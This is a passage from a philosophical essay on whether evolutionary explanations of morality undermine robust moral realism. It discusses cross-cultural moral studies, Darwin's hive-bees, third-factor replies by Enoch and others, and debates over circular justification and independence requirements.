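The procedure behind this striking result made favourable verdicts easy to find. Coders counted the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. Fairness turned up in only nine societies, and the coders' initial agreement about where it appeared was just 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then discussed the discrepancies until they agreed. The average society showed 4.4 of the seven values, but many of the gaps probably reflect thin records, since the researchers found more values in societies whose records had more paragraphs.

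Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the work to 256 societies by counting words by computer. They compiled lists of words associated with each value, such as "clan" for family and "gallant" for heroism, and measured how often these occurred in 9,653 paragraphs labelled in the archive as being about ethics. The frequencies varied only slightly by region and by how people got their food. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method found each value.

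| Value | 60 societies, read by people | Same 60, word count | All 256, word count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78 | 88 | 80 |
| Group | 73 | 95 | 90 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 74 |
| Bravery (word count adds generosity) | 53 | 92 | 81 |
| Respect for superiors | 58 | 92 | 84 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 47 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 78 |

The middle column shows how much the computer overcounts. In the paragraphs that people had already read, it flagged family values 579 times and was right 110 times. Word counts also can't distinguish "helping your family is good" from "helping your family is bad", so the larger study provides little evidence about approval. When Alfano and colleagues read some of the paragraphs, they found apparent exceptions. The !Kung of southern Africa don't value fighting and admire healers instead, and Pashtun adults encourage children to steal. Alfano and colleagues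 interpret such cases as conflicts between the seven values. They may be right, but almost any exception could be interpreted that way.

The archive has problems too. According to *Gods are watching and so what?*, a paper on belief in moralising gods, studies of coded ethnographies have systematic gaps, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes. The researchers also looked only for values that their theory had picked out in advance. Most societies moralise sex, for example, but a list built around cooperation leaves out most sexual morality.

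People nearly everywhere seem to approve of some form of loyalty to family, loyalty to the group, returning favours and respect for property, but they agree only at a very general level. Societies counted as respecting property differed over who could own land, goods or, in some cases, other people. Helping the group included going to war for it. Curry and colleagues also had the impression that societies ranked the values differently, some putting family above the group and others the group above family, but they couldn't measure this.

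Agreement also does not show that selection was the cause. Curry and colleagues treat the idea that morality has an innate basis as a hypothesis separate from their theory. People who face the same problem may think of the same solution, just as people in hot countries cover their heads without having a gene for doing so. A realist would add that people might agree because they have all noticed the same moral truth.

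### Darwin's hive-bees

Evidence about actual societies can't show what morality would have been like in creatures with a different way of life. Darwin imagined such creatures in *The Descent of Man* (1871). If people had been reared under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Darwin expected these creatures to still have a conscience, so they would share our capacity for moral judgement but use it to reach conclusions that horrify us.

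How easily could this have happened to us? Not very, one would think. Our ancestors were primates who had few young and cared for them for years, and a line of mothers who killed their fertile daughters would have died out. Given a body and a way of life like ours, some attachment to children may have been almost unavoidable. The bees therefore don't show that humans narrowly escaped a morality of fratricide. Like Street's lions and bonobos, they illustrate how the content of an evolved morality depends on the way the species lives. (Whether a belief that could not easily have been different is thereby secure is a separate question.)

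Solving problems of cooperation need not give a social species a morality like ours. Bees in a hive cooperate closely, yet they get rid of drones that are no longer useful. In a comment published with Curry and colleagues' paper, Smith and Kurzban mention the burying beetle, which kills some of its larvae and feeds them to the others. They argue that human morality isn't just an efficient way of helping relatives, since people think it wrong to kill one sibling to save five. The beetle also shows how little the seven values constrain a morality. A society of reflective burying beetles could accurately be described as believing in helping kin, even if it approved of killing some larvae to feed the others.

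### Replacing selection with culture

As Street points out, attributing human values to culture helps a realist only if culture pushed people towards moral truth. Suppose that fairness to strangers spread because towns whose merchants practised it grew rich and other towns copied them. The practice would have spread just as fast if there had been no moral fact about fairness, or if the moral truth had been that exploiting strangers is acceptable. The merchants' descendants would therefore face the same problem that Street raised about natural selection. Random genetic change would not help the realist either, since it has no more connection with moral truth than profit does.

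*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* suggests that social learning may help the realist. People who learn from one another pay some attention to evidence and consistency, and Michael Huemer has argued that good learners tend to gain influence and can then spread what they learn. Social learning has also worked very well in science and mathematics.

The comparison with science doesn't help a robust realist much. If engineers get their physics wrong, the bridge falls down, but irreducible moral truths cause nothing, so no society suffers because its moral beliefs are false. A cruel society might collapse, but because of what people did to one another, whatever the moral truth was. Consistency doesn't help much either, because Darwin's imagined bees, who think it their duty to kill their brothers, could have perfectly consistent moral beliefs.

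So debunkers can lose the argument about biology and still have a case against robust realism. But without an evolutionary history, they lose the scientific finding that supported their case, and it looks more like the old puzzle of how anyone could know about things that have no effects.

### Not knowing which history is true

Isserow argues that moral judgement could have evolved in ways that leave moral knowledge intact. The biologist Francisco Ayala thought that moral judgement was a by-product of three other abilities: anticipating the consequences of one's actions, judging some things more desirable than others, and choosing between courses of action. Selection favoured foresight, for example, because it helped people to make tools. Isserow thinks a moral realist could use Ayala's account, because many realists already say that people discover moral truths by general reasoning.

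This seems too generous to the realist. Someone can foresee that an act will cause pain, but to conclude that she should avoid it, she also needs the premise that pain is bad. Ayala's second ability is supposed to provide such premises, but he doesn't explain why creatures that rank things by desirability would rank them correctly. If selection didn't distort our starting points, the realist has one less worry but still needs a reason to think they are true.

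Isserow doesn't think anyone knows enough about the distant past to choose between Ayala's account and its rivals. She argues that this ignorance threatens moral knowledge even before the debunkers finish their research. In one example, Leia takes part in an experiment in which some people receive a placebo and others a drug that makes them form beliefs about colours at random. She doesn't know which she took, or how many people received each. Shown a square, she believes it is yellow. Even if she took the placebo, she can hardly claim to know that the square is yellow when she has no idea whether she was drugged. Isserow thinks that someone with no idea whether their moral faculties have a debunking history is in the same position.

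The argument would be far too strong if it applied whenever somebody could imagine a way of being wrong. Leia has a specific reason for doubt, since she knows that some participants took the drug. A debunker therefore has to show that the proposed history is a serious possibility, but not that it is established. The evidence probably meets that standard for parental partiality and perhaps for reciprocity. Someone who demands more will want a better account of how urges became judgements.

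### What agreement and disagreement imply about distance

Even if human values are largely uniform, they may not be correct. Societies that inherited the same emotions, or faced the same problems of living together, would agree whether or not they were right. Sixty societies that all value loyalty to kin could all be wrong about it, by a little or a great deal. Their agreement would be reassuring if they had found their values independently and would probably have disagreed had they been mistaken.

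If two societies have different values and a single moral truth applies to both, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose we could measure the distance between moral codes, and theirs were ten units apart. At least one code would have to be five or more units from the truth, because two codes that were both closer than that could not be ten units apart. Some apparent variation may not count, since people with the same values can need different rules in a desert and in a city. But it is hard to explain slavery that way. A society that thinks people can be property can't be as close to the truth about slavery as one that thinks they can't, unless both are far from it.

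Variation between societies improves the chance that *some* society is near the moral truth, because a varied set of moral codes covers more possibilities than a set of similar ones, but it doesn't show which society that is. The differences between human societies are also probably small compared with the difference between any of them and Darwin's bees. So these differences can show that some people must be at least a certain distance from moral truth, but they don't limit how far away everyone might be.

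## Third-factor replies

Berker's objection to Street left realists room for a third-factor reply, which explains the match between moral beliefs and moral truths by something connected to both, with neither causing the other. A successful reply would also put some limit on how far everyone might be from moral truth, which comparing human societies could not do.

### Enoch's explanation

David Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, defends robust realism but thinks Street and others have found a real problem for it. In his view, the strongest version of the problem is that realists must explain a correlation between moral beliefs and moral truths, since they think that when people believe an act is wrong, it often is.

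We usually explain a correlation by showing that one side produces the other. Thermometer readings match the temperature, for example, because heat makes the liquid expand. In *David Enoch, Taking Morality Seriously*, a review of Enoch's later book, Faraci (2012) explains why robust realists can't account for the correlation between moral beliefs and moral truths this way. On their view, moral truths don't depend on anyone's beliefs, can't cause beliefs, and don't reduce to natural facts that could cause them.

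But two clocks can agree without affecting each other if the same person set them both. Leibniz thought God had arranged for minds and bodies to keep in step in roughly this way, and called it pre-established harmony. Enoch borrows the phrase for an explanation that uses evolution instead of God:

1. Survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good.
2. Natural selection favoured creatures whose evaluative tendencies led them to survive and reproduce.
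3. These tendencies led people to believe that it is good to feed their children, avoid danger and cooperate with their neighbours.
4. Such things promote survival, so if survival is somewhat good, they usually are good, and the beliefs are roughly true.

The goodness of survival plays no causal role in this explanation. Enoch can accept Street's adaptive link account and add only that selection happened to favour behaviour that promoted something good.

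Enoch intends his first premise to be modest. Survival need not be the most important good, or even good in itself, since it might be good only because other goods require being alive. The premise also allows that some creatures may be so evil that the world would be better without them. Enoch also thinks the correlation he has to explain is fairly weak, because no sensible realist thinks moral intuitions are infallible. People who began with crude moral beliefs could have improved them by removing inconsistencies and drawing analogies.

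One complication for the second premise is that selection favours creatures that leave more descendants than their rivals, which isn't the same as favouring survival in general. A male lion can leave more descendants by killing another male's cubs. If survival is good no matter who survives, selection has pushed lions' treatment of cubs away from what is good, and it may have done the same to human feelings about outsiders. Enoch can count these feelings among our errors, but then we should expect his explanation to work best for judgements about matters in which one creature's success did not come at another's expense.

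### Rights and the needs of societies

Erik Wielenberg's third factor is a set of cognitive faculties, such as reason. According to Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, which criticises his view, he relies on the idea that if rights exist at all, having these faculties guarantees having rights. Humans evolved the faculties because they were useful, and the same faculties enable people to think that they have rights. So anyone who can believe that she has rights does have them, even though the rights did not cause the belief.

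Wielenberg's premise leaves room for error about rights. A creature too simple to have rights would also be too simple to believe that it had them, but a creature that has rights could still fail to believe it. Reason makes the belief possible, but whether a creature forms it also depends on what the creature cares about. Street's reflective social insects, who value their own lives only so far as they are useful to everyone else, would have all the relevant faculties. If Wielenberg's premise is true, they would have rights, and they might all deny it. The premise also doesn't settle *which* rights people have, which is what most arguments about rights concern.

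*Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics* (Mogensen 2014) describes David Copp's view that a moral claim is true if and because the moral code that would best enable a society to meet its needs includes or implies a corresponding norm. A society needs to reproduce itself, have members who cooperate peacefully, and get on with its neighbours. Natural selection plausibly favoured moral tendencies that helped meet these needs, so the moral beliefs we would expect people to evolve overlap a good deal with those that Copp's theory counts as true.

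Copp is a naturalist, however, and his *Morality in a Natural World* sets out to defend moral naturalism without giving up moral realism. Facts about what a society needs are natural facts with ordinary effects, so his theory can't rescue robust realism. It also faces Street's question of how naturalists know they have picked the right natural facts. Why should morality depend on the needs of societies and not on the welfare of every creature that can suffer? A robust realist could borrow Copp's norm without his naturalism and treat it as an irreducible moral truth that people ought to follow codes that serve their society's needs. But the realist would then have to explain why the codes that selection favoured are also the ones people ought to follow, which is much the same position as Enoch's.

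Copp also keeps human values close to moral truth partly by tying moral truth to each society's way of life. In a society of Darwin's hive-bees, the code that best kept the hive going might require sisters to kill their brothers. If so, killing them would seem to be right in that society. The theory offers no independent moral truth by which to judge the bees.

### Pleasure and pain

In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune uses pleasure instead of survival as the third factor. He assumes that pleasure is usually good, and pain usually bad, for whoever feels it. Natural selection led animals to pursue useful things largely by making those things pleasant. Creatures that enjoyed nutritious food, sex, social status and the welfare of their children pursued these things more vigorously, and so left more offspring who enjoyed them too. Humans came to judge these things good, and if pleasure is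 usually good, those judgements are usually true.

On this account, evolution shaped what is good for us as well as what we believe is good. By making certain foods pleasant to eat, it made eating them good for the eater and also led the eater to believe so. If our ancestors had evolved to enjoy something quite different, that would have been good for them, and they would have believed that it was.

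Selection may also have given people tendencies that have little to do with pleasure. Skarsaune takes three examples from Street: repaying good with good and ill with ill, admiring altruists, and treating outsiders worse. He thinks these influence people's beliefs less strongly. Christians have rejected the first, Nietzsche rejected the second, and most people Skarsaune knows reject the third, whereas we can't help thinking that starving is bad. He admits that these quick remarks don't settle how strong the other influences are.

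Skarsaune argues that realists are safe whether or not pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, so he doesn't try to prove that premise. If it is true, evolution has pushed many of our judgements towards the truth. If it is false, a realist has to admit that many or most of our value judgements are false, perhaps including that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin, that army cooks should try to make the food taste good, and that root-canal surgery is better with an anaesthetic. But this is no reason to reject realism, because in that case those judgements really are false.

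The third-factor reply is a clever defence of realism, but it does little to limit how far human values could be from moral truth. It implies that we are either roughly right or hopelessly wrong, and gives no reason to think either is more likely.

Skarsaune's premise is also limited to what is good *for whoever feels the pleasure*, so it doesn't imply that anyone else has a reason to care. If a lion enjoys killing a rival's cubs, then killing them is to that extent good for him, and he would be right to think so. The premise doesn't settle whether he ought to do it. So even if Skarsaune is right about pleasure, he has vindicated much of what people believe about their own good but little of what they believe about morality.

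Street anticipated that realists would appeal to pain, and she argued that doing so wouldn't help them. She suggested that a sensation is plausibly a pain only if the creature experiences it, without reflection, as something to stop or avoid. In support, she mentioned patients who say, after certain drugs or operations, that they feel the same sensation as before but that it no longer bothers them.

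A realist who rejects this answer must treat pain as a sensation that somebody could come to enjoy. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a miracle drug and starts to like what he feels. The realist has to insist that the sensation still gives him a reason to get rid of it, which is hard to believe. The Darwinian dilemma also returns, because creatures that enjoyed the feeling of a breaking bone would have left few descendants, so evolution explains why nearly everyone dislikes such sensations.

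Alternatively, the realist might accept that a sensation is a pain only if the sufferer minds it. Then pain is bad partly because of the sufferer's attitude, and Street concludes that its badness is not independent of our evaluative attitudes.

Skarsaune replies that Street conflates several states of mind. Disliking a sensation and wanting it to stop are different from believing that it is bad or that there is a reason to stop it. Pain can't require either of those beliefs, since otherwise animals that lack concepts would feel no pain. It may well require dislike, but Nagel and Parfit, who are clear examples of realists about the badness of pain, never denied that. On Skarsaune's understanding of realism, the badness of pain has to be independent only of what people believe or judge about it.

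Skarsaune has the stronger argument in this exchange. Realists can say that a sensation is bad only if the sufferer dislikes it, just as they can let Hitler's depravity depend on his own attitudes, and also hold that the general principle "disliked sensations are bad" is true whatever anyone thinks of it. Street can still ask how we know the principle, since creatures that hate pain would presumably believe it whether or not it was true. The argument about pain therefore does not refute realism, but it leaves the realist's premise unsupported.

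### The unopened envelope

A thought experiment about a robot shows what a genuine common cause would require. An engineer builds a robot whose goal is to make the world as good as possible by a standard written on a sheet of paper in a sealed envelope. Nobody has opened the envelope or knows where the standard came from. The robot has strong intuitions that the standard favours making helium. The engineer later explains that he chose these intuitions by phoning a friend and asking what reminded her of apple pie, and for some reason she thought of helium.

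The robot should stop trusting its intuitions, because the friend's associations are no evidence about what is on the paper. Thinking harder won't help, because it would only make the robot's intuitions in favor of helium more consistent.

Learning that the paper could not have favoured anything other than what it does wouldn't help either. The billionth digit of pi could not have been different, but someone whose hunch that it is 9 came from a source unrelated to pi should not trust it. Nor would it help if the friend had been bound to say helium. Realists sometimes point out that basic moral truths are necessary, or that humans could hardly have evolved to be indifferent to their children. Both may be true, but if the paper in fact favours oxygen, the matching facts about the paper and the friend would just mean that the robot was bound to be wrong.

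Now suppose a witch threw a dart at the periodic table, wrote the element it hit on the paper, and cast a spell that made the friend associate that element with apple pie. The paper and the robot still had no effect on each other. But if the robot learns about the witch, its intuitions become excellent evidence of which element is on the paper, because if the dart had hit oxygen, the witch would have written oxygen and the robot's intuitions would have favoured it.

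Suppose the robot knows the paper favours one of the 118 elements and has no reason to expect one more than another. Without the witch, its intuitions leave the probability of helium at 1 in 118, or less than 1%. With the witch, the probability is close to 100%.

Without a witch, the robot might try to reason like Enoch, saying that its intuitions are accurate because they came from what the friend associates with apple pie, and the paper favours whatever she associates with apple pie. But she associates apple pie with helium, so the probability that the paper favours what she associates with it is also 1 in 118, and the explanation relies on a premise exactly as doubtful as its conclusion.

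Enoch's explanation resembles this one more than it resembles the witch. The fact that feeding a child helps it to survive can explain both why parents believe they should do it and, *given* that survival is good, why they are right. But nothing about evolution explains why survival is good. Faraci reports that Enoch accepts that some basic connections between moral and natural properties have no explanation at all, so there can be no witch who fixed these connections and also shaped our beliefs. (Faraci also thinks that Enoch has misidentified the form of his own solution. The contrast with the witch suggests one way in which he might have.)

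Killoren (2021), in *An Occasionalist Response to Korman and Locke*, offers robust realists a version of the third-factor reply that looks more like a common cause. Suppose an onlooker sees a hoodlum set fire to a cat. The fact that the fire hurts the cat makes the act wrong and also causes the onlooker to believe that it is wrong. Killoren thinks this version works better than Enoch's against one argument that robust realists ought to give up their moral beliefs.

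The cat's pain does lie behind both the onlooker's belief that the act is wrong and the truth of that belief. But it does not ensure that the two match, as the witch ensured that the paper and the intuitions favoured the same element. Whether seeing the pain leads the onlooker to believe that the act is wrong depends on his temperament, and the hoodlum, who also sees that the cat is in pain, may not believe it. We still need to explain why the onlooker's temperament fits the moral truth and the hoodlum's does not. Killoren takes the name "occasionalism" from philosophers who held that God causes everything in our minds and everything in the world and, being good, makes the two match, but his own version has no God to ensure the match.

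A realist might object that people are not like the robot, because anyone who understands what agony is can see that it is bad. That may be true, but she would then be relying on moral insight and would no longer need the third factor.

### Whether the coincidence has only moved

Mogensen makes the objection in a general form. Suppose that certain norms spread because they promote a peaceful, cooperative life, and that they are correct for the same reason. We can then ask whether it is just a coincidence that what made the norms spread also makes them correct. A realist could look for another factor to explain this, but the same question would arise about that factor. Unless he keeps adding factors forever, he has to accept a coincidence somewhere, so the third factor only changes where the coincidence occurs.

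Enoch largely accepts this. He admits that a small miracle remains, namely that evolution "aimed" at something good, and that this makes robust realism somewhat less plausible. But he thinks we should judge theories by their overall plausibility and that robust realism can withstand the loss. He also argues that the loss is smaller than it looks, because his explanation replaces many coincidences, one for each kind of moral belief, with a single one. He adds that it is hard to see how evolution could have "aimed" at anything else, and that we may need similar luck to explain why evolution made us good at mathematics.

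Needing one coincidence instead of many can make it much more likely that all of someone's moral beliefs are true. If someone has twenty moral beliefs, each with an independent and even chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is less than one in a million. If all twenty follow from a single premise that has an even chance of being true, the chance is at least one half. But this helps only if the premise is reasonably probable to begin with. The robot also needs only one coincidence, between the friend's association and the paper, and it would still be very unlikely to be right.

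Evolution could hardly have favoured anything except reproductive success, and if survival is good, perhaps it is necessarily good. A realist might conclude that there was never any chance of a mismatch. Mogensen replies that this confuses the chance of an outcome with how confident we should have been about it beforehand. He imagines someone picking a coin at random from a thousand, of which one is heavily biased towards heads and the rest are fair. She should think it very unlikely that her coin will land heads a hundred times in a row. But if it does, she should conclude that she probably picked the biased one, and that her coin had a high chance of doing this all along.

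This also applies to Copp's reply, which Street called "trivially question-begging" because she thought it took our moral views for granted. Mogensen thinks the charge is unfair, since Copp claims only that *if* our moral beliefs are roughly true, it is no accident that they are. But that conditional could be true even if we had little reason to expect our moral beliefs to be true.

Mogensen nevertheless thinks realists can accept the relocated coincidence, because explanations have to stop somewhere. He defines a coincidence as a pair of facts that don't explain each other and have no relevant explanation in common. Many such pairs exist. For example, the thirteenth digits of pi and *e* are both 9, and nobody thinks this casts doubt on mathematics. He even argues that constructivists must accept a coincidence between what selection favoured and what is true. Selection may explain why a woman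 believes she has reason to protect her children, but if constructivism is correct, the belief is true because it coheres with her other judgements, regardless of how she came to hold it.

Some coincidences are suspicious, though. If two people ran into each other every 13 July for thirty years, we would suspect they had arranged it. Mogensen, following the philosopher Paul Horwich, calls a coincidence suspicious when it would have been very improbable given what we believed, and some reasonably plausible alternative would have led us to expect it. Constructivism does have an advantage here, because it leads us to expect that a coherent set of beliefs about our own reasons will be mostly true, wherever the beliefs came from. Realism together with evolution gives us no reason to expect this.

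But having no reason to expect a match is different from having a reason to expect a mismatch. Mogensen thinks that debunkers need the second and have not established it. (Whether they could depends on how we should assign probabilities to the possible moral truths.)

So the objection does not refute Enoch, but it shows that his explanation, on its own, helps only people who are already confident that survival is good. They can use it to explain why many of their other beliefs are true. It gives no reassurance to someone who has begun to doubt that survival is good because she has learned that evolution would have made her believe it whether or not it was true. Whether she should have given up that premise is a separate dispute, since, as Klenk argues in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, some circularity seems unavoidable in explaining why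 any class of beliefs is reliable.

### Roughly right and exactly right

If Enoch's premise is true and his explanation works, humans would be roughly right about a fair number of moral questions, especially where survival and welfare are at stake and nobody gains at anyone else's expense. That would be valuable, because if survival is good and agony is bad, we can rule out some of the most disturbing possibilities, such as a moral truth on which people ought to starve their children.

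But Enoch's premise that survival is "at least somewhat good" doesn't specify how good. It is compatible with a moral truth on which knowledge or beauty matters a thousand times more than anyone's life. The premise is easy to accept because it is modest, but for the same reason it rules out little. Enoch also claims that the correlation between human values and moral truth is weak. A weak correlation is easier to explain than a strong one, but it allows human values to be further from the truth.

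Even if evolution gave people values close to the moral truth, reflection might not take them the rest of the way, as the robot example shows. Suppose the paper favours oxygen. The robot is extraordinarily lucky to start with helium, since it could have favoured anything, including things that are not elements. But nothing in its intuitions suggests that helium is a mistake, so making them more consistent will never lead it to oxygen.

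Reflection can sometimes bring us closer to the truth even if we start out mostly mistaken. Street denied this, but Mogensen calls her claim "simply false". He borrows an example from Michael Huemer, in which six witnesses tell a detective the number plate of a getaway car. Two independently report the same number, while the other four give wildly different ones. The detective can reasonably conclude that the two are right, even though most of the reports were false.

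Mogensen also gives a moral example. Someone believes that it is wrong to kill humans except in an extreme emergency, that it is fine to kill animals without a very important reason, and that species makes no moral difference. When she notices the conflict, she decides that animals deserve much more protection than she had thought and humans slightly less. If she was right about species, her beliefs are now closer to the truth.

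These examples show that reflection *can* correct errors, but both depend on something the realist may not have. The detective can trust the two witnesses because they are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently, whereas intuitions that evolved under the same pressures may share their errors. The person who was worried about animals knew that she had to change something, but consistency alone could not determine what, because she could have become just as consistent by deciding that species matters after all.

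The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks that humans have five innate moral foundations, and that political liberals rely almost entirely on two of them, welfare and fairness, while conservatives use all five. Mogensen thinks this helps the realist, because liberals already believe that evolution gave people a lot of bad moral guidance, so they aren't committed to thinking that selection was remarkably good at producing true moral beliefs.

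But Haidt's view, if right, also implies that people can start with the same inherited tendencies, think about them, and end up with quite different moral outlooks. We could know that the starting point was roughly right and still not know who had moved closer to the truth and who had moved away from it.

Small disagreements about why something is good can also have large consequences. Suppose one person thinks survival is good because the living can enjoy themselves, and another thinks it is good because they can accomplish things. Both would feed their children and stay away from cliffs, and natural selection would have favoured them equally. But if they were offered a drug that gives a lifetime of bliss and makes any further accomplishment impossible, then by their own standards the first should take it and the second should refuse. Our ancestors never faced such a choice, so even a perfect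 explanation of why they were right about food and cliffs would not establish which person is right about the drug.

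## Whether moral beliefs may be used to defend moral beliefs

Every third-factor reply starts from a moral claim. Enoch's starts from the claim that survival is good, and Wielenberg's starts from a claim about which creatures have rights. If the starting claim is true, evolution helps explain why many other moral beliefs are true. But evolution could have led people to accept such claims whether or not they were true, so debunkers object that realists are not entitled to assume them.

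### The charge of circularity

*The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon, 2021) describes a man, Alex, whose colleague tells him she drugged his morning coffee. In trials, the drug did nothing to half the subjects and gave the other half vivid hallucinations of geese for a day or two. On his way home, Alex sees three geese in a field. He reasons that he can't be hallucinating, because if he were, he would only be imagining that he saw geese, and he really does see three.

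This is a bad argument, even if the drug had no effect on Alex and the geese are there. He would have reasoned the same way, and felt just as sure, if he had been hallucinating. Street thinks realists do much the same when they reply to her that survival is good. Dworkin did so most openly when he suggested that we count ourselves lucky that evolution gave us true beliefs. *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism* compares him to a patient who accepts that she is colour-blind but congratulates herself on having got this colour right. She could know that only if she had something like a set of labelled colour cards, and the realist has nothing like that for morality.

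### Perception and induction

Realists answer that if we could never defend one moral belief by appealing to another, the same standard would rule out nearly everything anyone believes. Vavova applies it to the senses. If we had to justify our trust in them without relying on them, we would fail, because we can check our eyes against our ears but have nothing with which to check all the senses at once. We would also have to set aside everything people have learned by observation, including the theory of evolution, so the debunker would lose her own main premise.

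Induction, which means drawing conclusions about new cases from past ones, is in the same position. Every tiger people have come across ate meat, so we expect the next one to as well. If someone asks why past tigers are any guide to the next one, we can reply that this kind of reasoning has worked well so far. But its past success is a reason to rely on it tomorrow only if we already accept induction.

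Katzke quotes Parfit's clock analogy in *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*. A despot might demand proof that a clock is right while forbidding any assumptions about what time it is. Nobody could provide the proof, but that would not be evidence that the clock was wrong.

Vavova concludes that people may keep a belief they can't support independently, but must give it up if they have good reason to think it is mistaken.

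The clock analogy helps Parfit less than it seems to. If the owner learns that the clockmaker set the hands without checking the time, she has a reason to stop trusting the clock, even though she still has no idea what time it is. Debunkers think that evolutionary history gives us a similar reason to stop trusting our moral beliefs.

### Better and worse circles

Street accepts that every defence of perception is circular but denies that all such defences are equally bad. Suppose a woman sees six chairs and a table, notes that evolution gave her the ability to see them, and concludes that evolution gave her good eyesight. She has only repeated what she saw. A better defence is that animals can run into objects, eat them and be eaten by them, so animals that detected objects accurately tended to leave more offspring, and humans are descended from those animals. This defence also relies on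 what people learned through their senses, but it explains how the senses came to be accurate. Street thinks third-factor replies are like the woman's argument.

A book that ends with "Everything in this book is true" is no more trustworthy for it, because a book of lies could end the same way. An encyclopaedia might instead include a long article about its own editors, describing the archives they used and the errors they corrected. A reader with no other books would still be relying on the encyclopaedia for evidence of its own reliability, but she could compare the article with the other entries and might find inconsistencies.

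The study of perception likewise sometimes gives us reason to doubt perception. People discovered by looking and measuring that a straight stick looks bent in water and that some people cannot tell red from green.

Third-factor replies can give us limited grounds for revising our moral beliefs. If survival is good no matter who survives, the evolutionary history that supports parental love counts against hostility to outsiders. So Enoch's explanation does more than endorse the beliefs we already hold. But Darwin's hive-bees could use it just as well to defend theirs. A reflective bee could assume that the good of the hive is what matters, observe that selection favoured bees who served the hive, and conclude that her belief that she should kill her brothers is true, and not by accident.

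Debunkers can allow some circular arguments and still reject Enoch's, because creatures with completely different values could make the same argument just as successfully. Creatures with wildly inaccurate eyesight could not rely on their eyesight to defend its accuracy for long, because they would soon have fatal accidents. The evolutionary account of perception explains why our ancestors would have died if their senses had badly misled them, but Enoch's account does not explain why anything would have gone wrong for them if survival had not been good.

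### Whether debunkers need moral beliefs too

Vavova argues that a ban on moral assumptions would also stop debunkers from making their own argument. They think evolution misled us because the beliefs that helped our ancestors to reproduce are different from the true ones. She agrees that they are different, but argues that we need moral beliefs to know this. For example, it may have been advantageous to distrust people who look different. We can say that evolution favored a false belief in this case only because we already believe that racial discrimination is wrong.

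If debunkers forbid all moral assumptions, they cannot rule out that morality consists in promoting survival and that evolution led us to true moral beliefs. If they allow moral assumptions, a realist can assume that pain is bad and use evolution to explain how people came to know it.

Katzke thinks Street can avoid the problem because she doesn't have to assert the moral premise herself. She only needs realists to accept it, and hardly any realist thinks that whatever spreads one's genes is right. But realists accept the premise because of particular beliefs about where the advantageous and the right diverge, and these beliefs also imply that the two overlap elsewhere. Someone can consistently think that evolution misled us about outsiders but not about pain.

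Some realists deny that morality could have been about just anything. Terence Cuneo and Shafer-Landau argue that certain basic moral claims, such as that pain is bad, are part of the concept of morality, so anyone who rejected them would be talking about something else. This might give the realist a starting point that doesn't depend on intuition alone. But reflective insects could have a similar concept that included serving the colony. Each side could be right about its own concept, and we still wouldn't know which concept, if either, picks out what anyone really has reason to do.

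### Judging reliability from outside

Koon thinks Vavova is wrong to suppose that we need to know something about a subject before we can discover that we are bad at it. In one of his examples, a physicist gives Pete a black box and tells him that it detects morphic resonance fields, which Pete has never heard of. The box clicks from time to time. Pete phones a number printed on it and learns that the box is a metronome that the manufacturer discarded because it couldn't keep time. He still doesn't know what morphic resonance fields are or whether they exist, but he should stop believing that the box detects them.

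Koon argues that a thing designed for one task, by an engineer or by natural selection, is usually useless for a task picked at random. The heart, for example, pumps blood well but can't do arithmetic. Selection shaped our moral thinking mainly to help our ancestors cooperate, so without other evidence we should expect it to be bad at detecting moral truths.

This argument depends on an independence requirement: when we have reason to doubt a way of forming beliefs, we must judge its reliability without using the beliefs it produced. Alex broke this requirement when he appealed to the geese. Koon thinks that if the remaining evidence suggests, on balance, that the way of forming beliefs is unreliable, we are no longer justified in holding those beliefs.

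The requirement is weaker than the one Vavova criticised. It applies only when independent evidence counts against a method. Evolution provides no such evidence against eyesight, so no one has to prove that the senses work. The requirement also allows us to trust some abilities that evolved for other purposes. Writing is too recent for people to have evolved to read, but anyone can test her reading by writing a message and having a friend read it aloud. Koon thinks we have no comparable test for moral beliefs.

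That answers the charge of general scepticism fairly well. But a realist may object that detecting moral truth is not a task picked at random, because morality is obviously concerned with how people live together. Koon gives an example of the kind of background knowledge the realist would need. Someone who knows nothing about medicinal plants should doubt that a piece of bark will cure a headache, since bark evolved to protect trees. But her doubts should disappear if she learns that it is willow bark, which contains a compound from which chemists derived aspirin. The realist thinks she has similar background knowledge about morality and cooperation. Koon replies that the realist believes the two are connected only because cooperative acts seem right to her, so she is relying on the moral intuitions in question.

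Koon also imagines explorers who meet aliens much like us, except that the aliens feel a moral obligation to keep out of certain forests. When asked why, the aliens can say only that the forests are forbidden. The explorers find lead deposits there and work out that the ground probably once held radioactive thorium, which would have caused mutations in the aliens' eggs and sperm. Natural selection would then have favoured aliens who felt they must stay away. Koon thinks the aliens should give up the belief once they hear this, and that only chauvinism makes us treat our own moral beliefs differently.

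It is hard to disagree with him about the forests, but part of the reason may be that the taboo is unconnected to anything else we care about. We judge it pointless by comparing it with our other moral beliefs, and nobody can do that with all of morality at once. So the example supports debunking in general more clearly than it supports the independence requirement.

Koon calls that requirement the least secure part of his argument. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, for example, thinks people should weigh all their evidence together, without setting any aside. On a view like his, our strong conviction that torturing children is wrong could carry some weight against the evolutionary history, though perhaps not enough.

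### Whether the principle undermines itself

If the independence requirement discredits moral beliefs because of how they evolved, it may also discredit beliefs about evidence, including belief in the requirement itself. Natural selection presumably led people to treat past tigers as evidence about the next one because those who did so were less likely to be eaten. They didn't need insight into an irreducible truth about what counts as evidence to gain this advantage. Vavova argues that debunkers who discredit all beliefs about reasons can't then offer anyone a reason to give up their moral beliefs.

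Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, replies that we can't debunk our standards of evidence because scientists know too little about how those standards evolved. But he doesn't want to rely on this. He suggests that the standards may have evolved to help people form true beliefs about their surroundings, or to help them agree with the rest of their tribe. On either explanation, selection did not favour the standards for being true.

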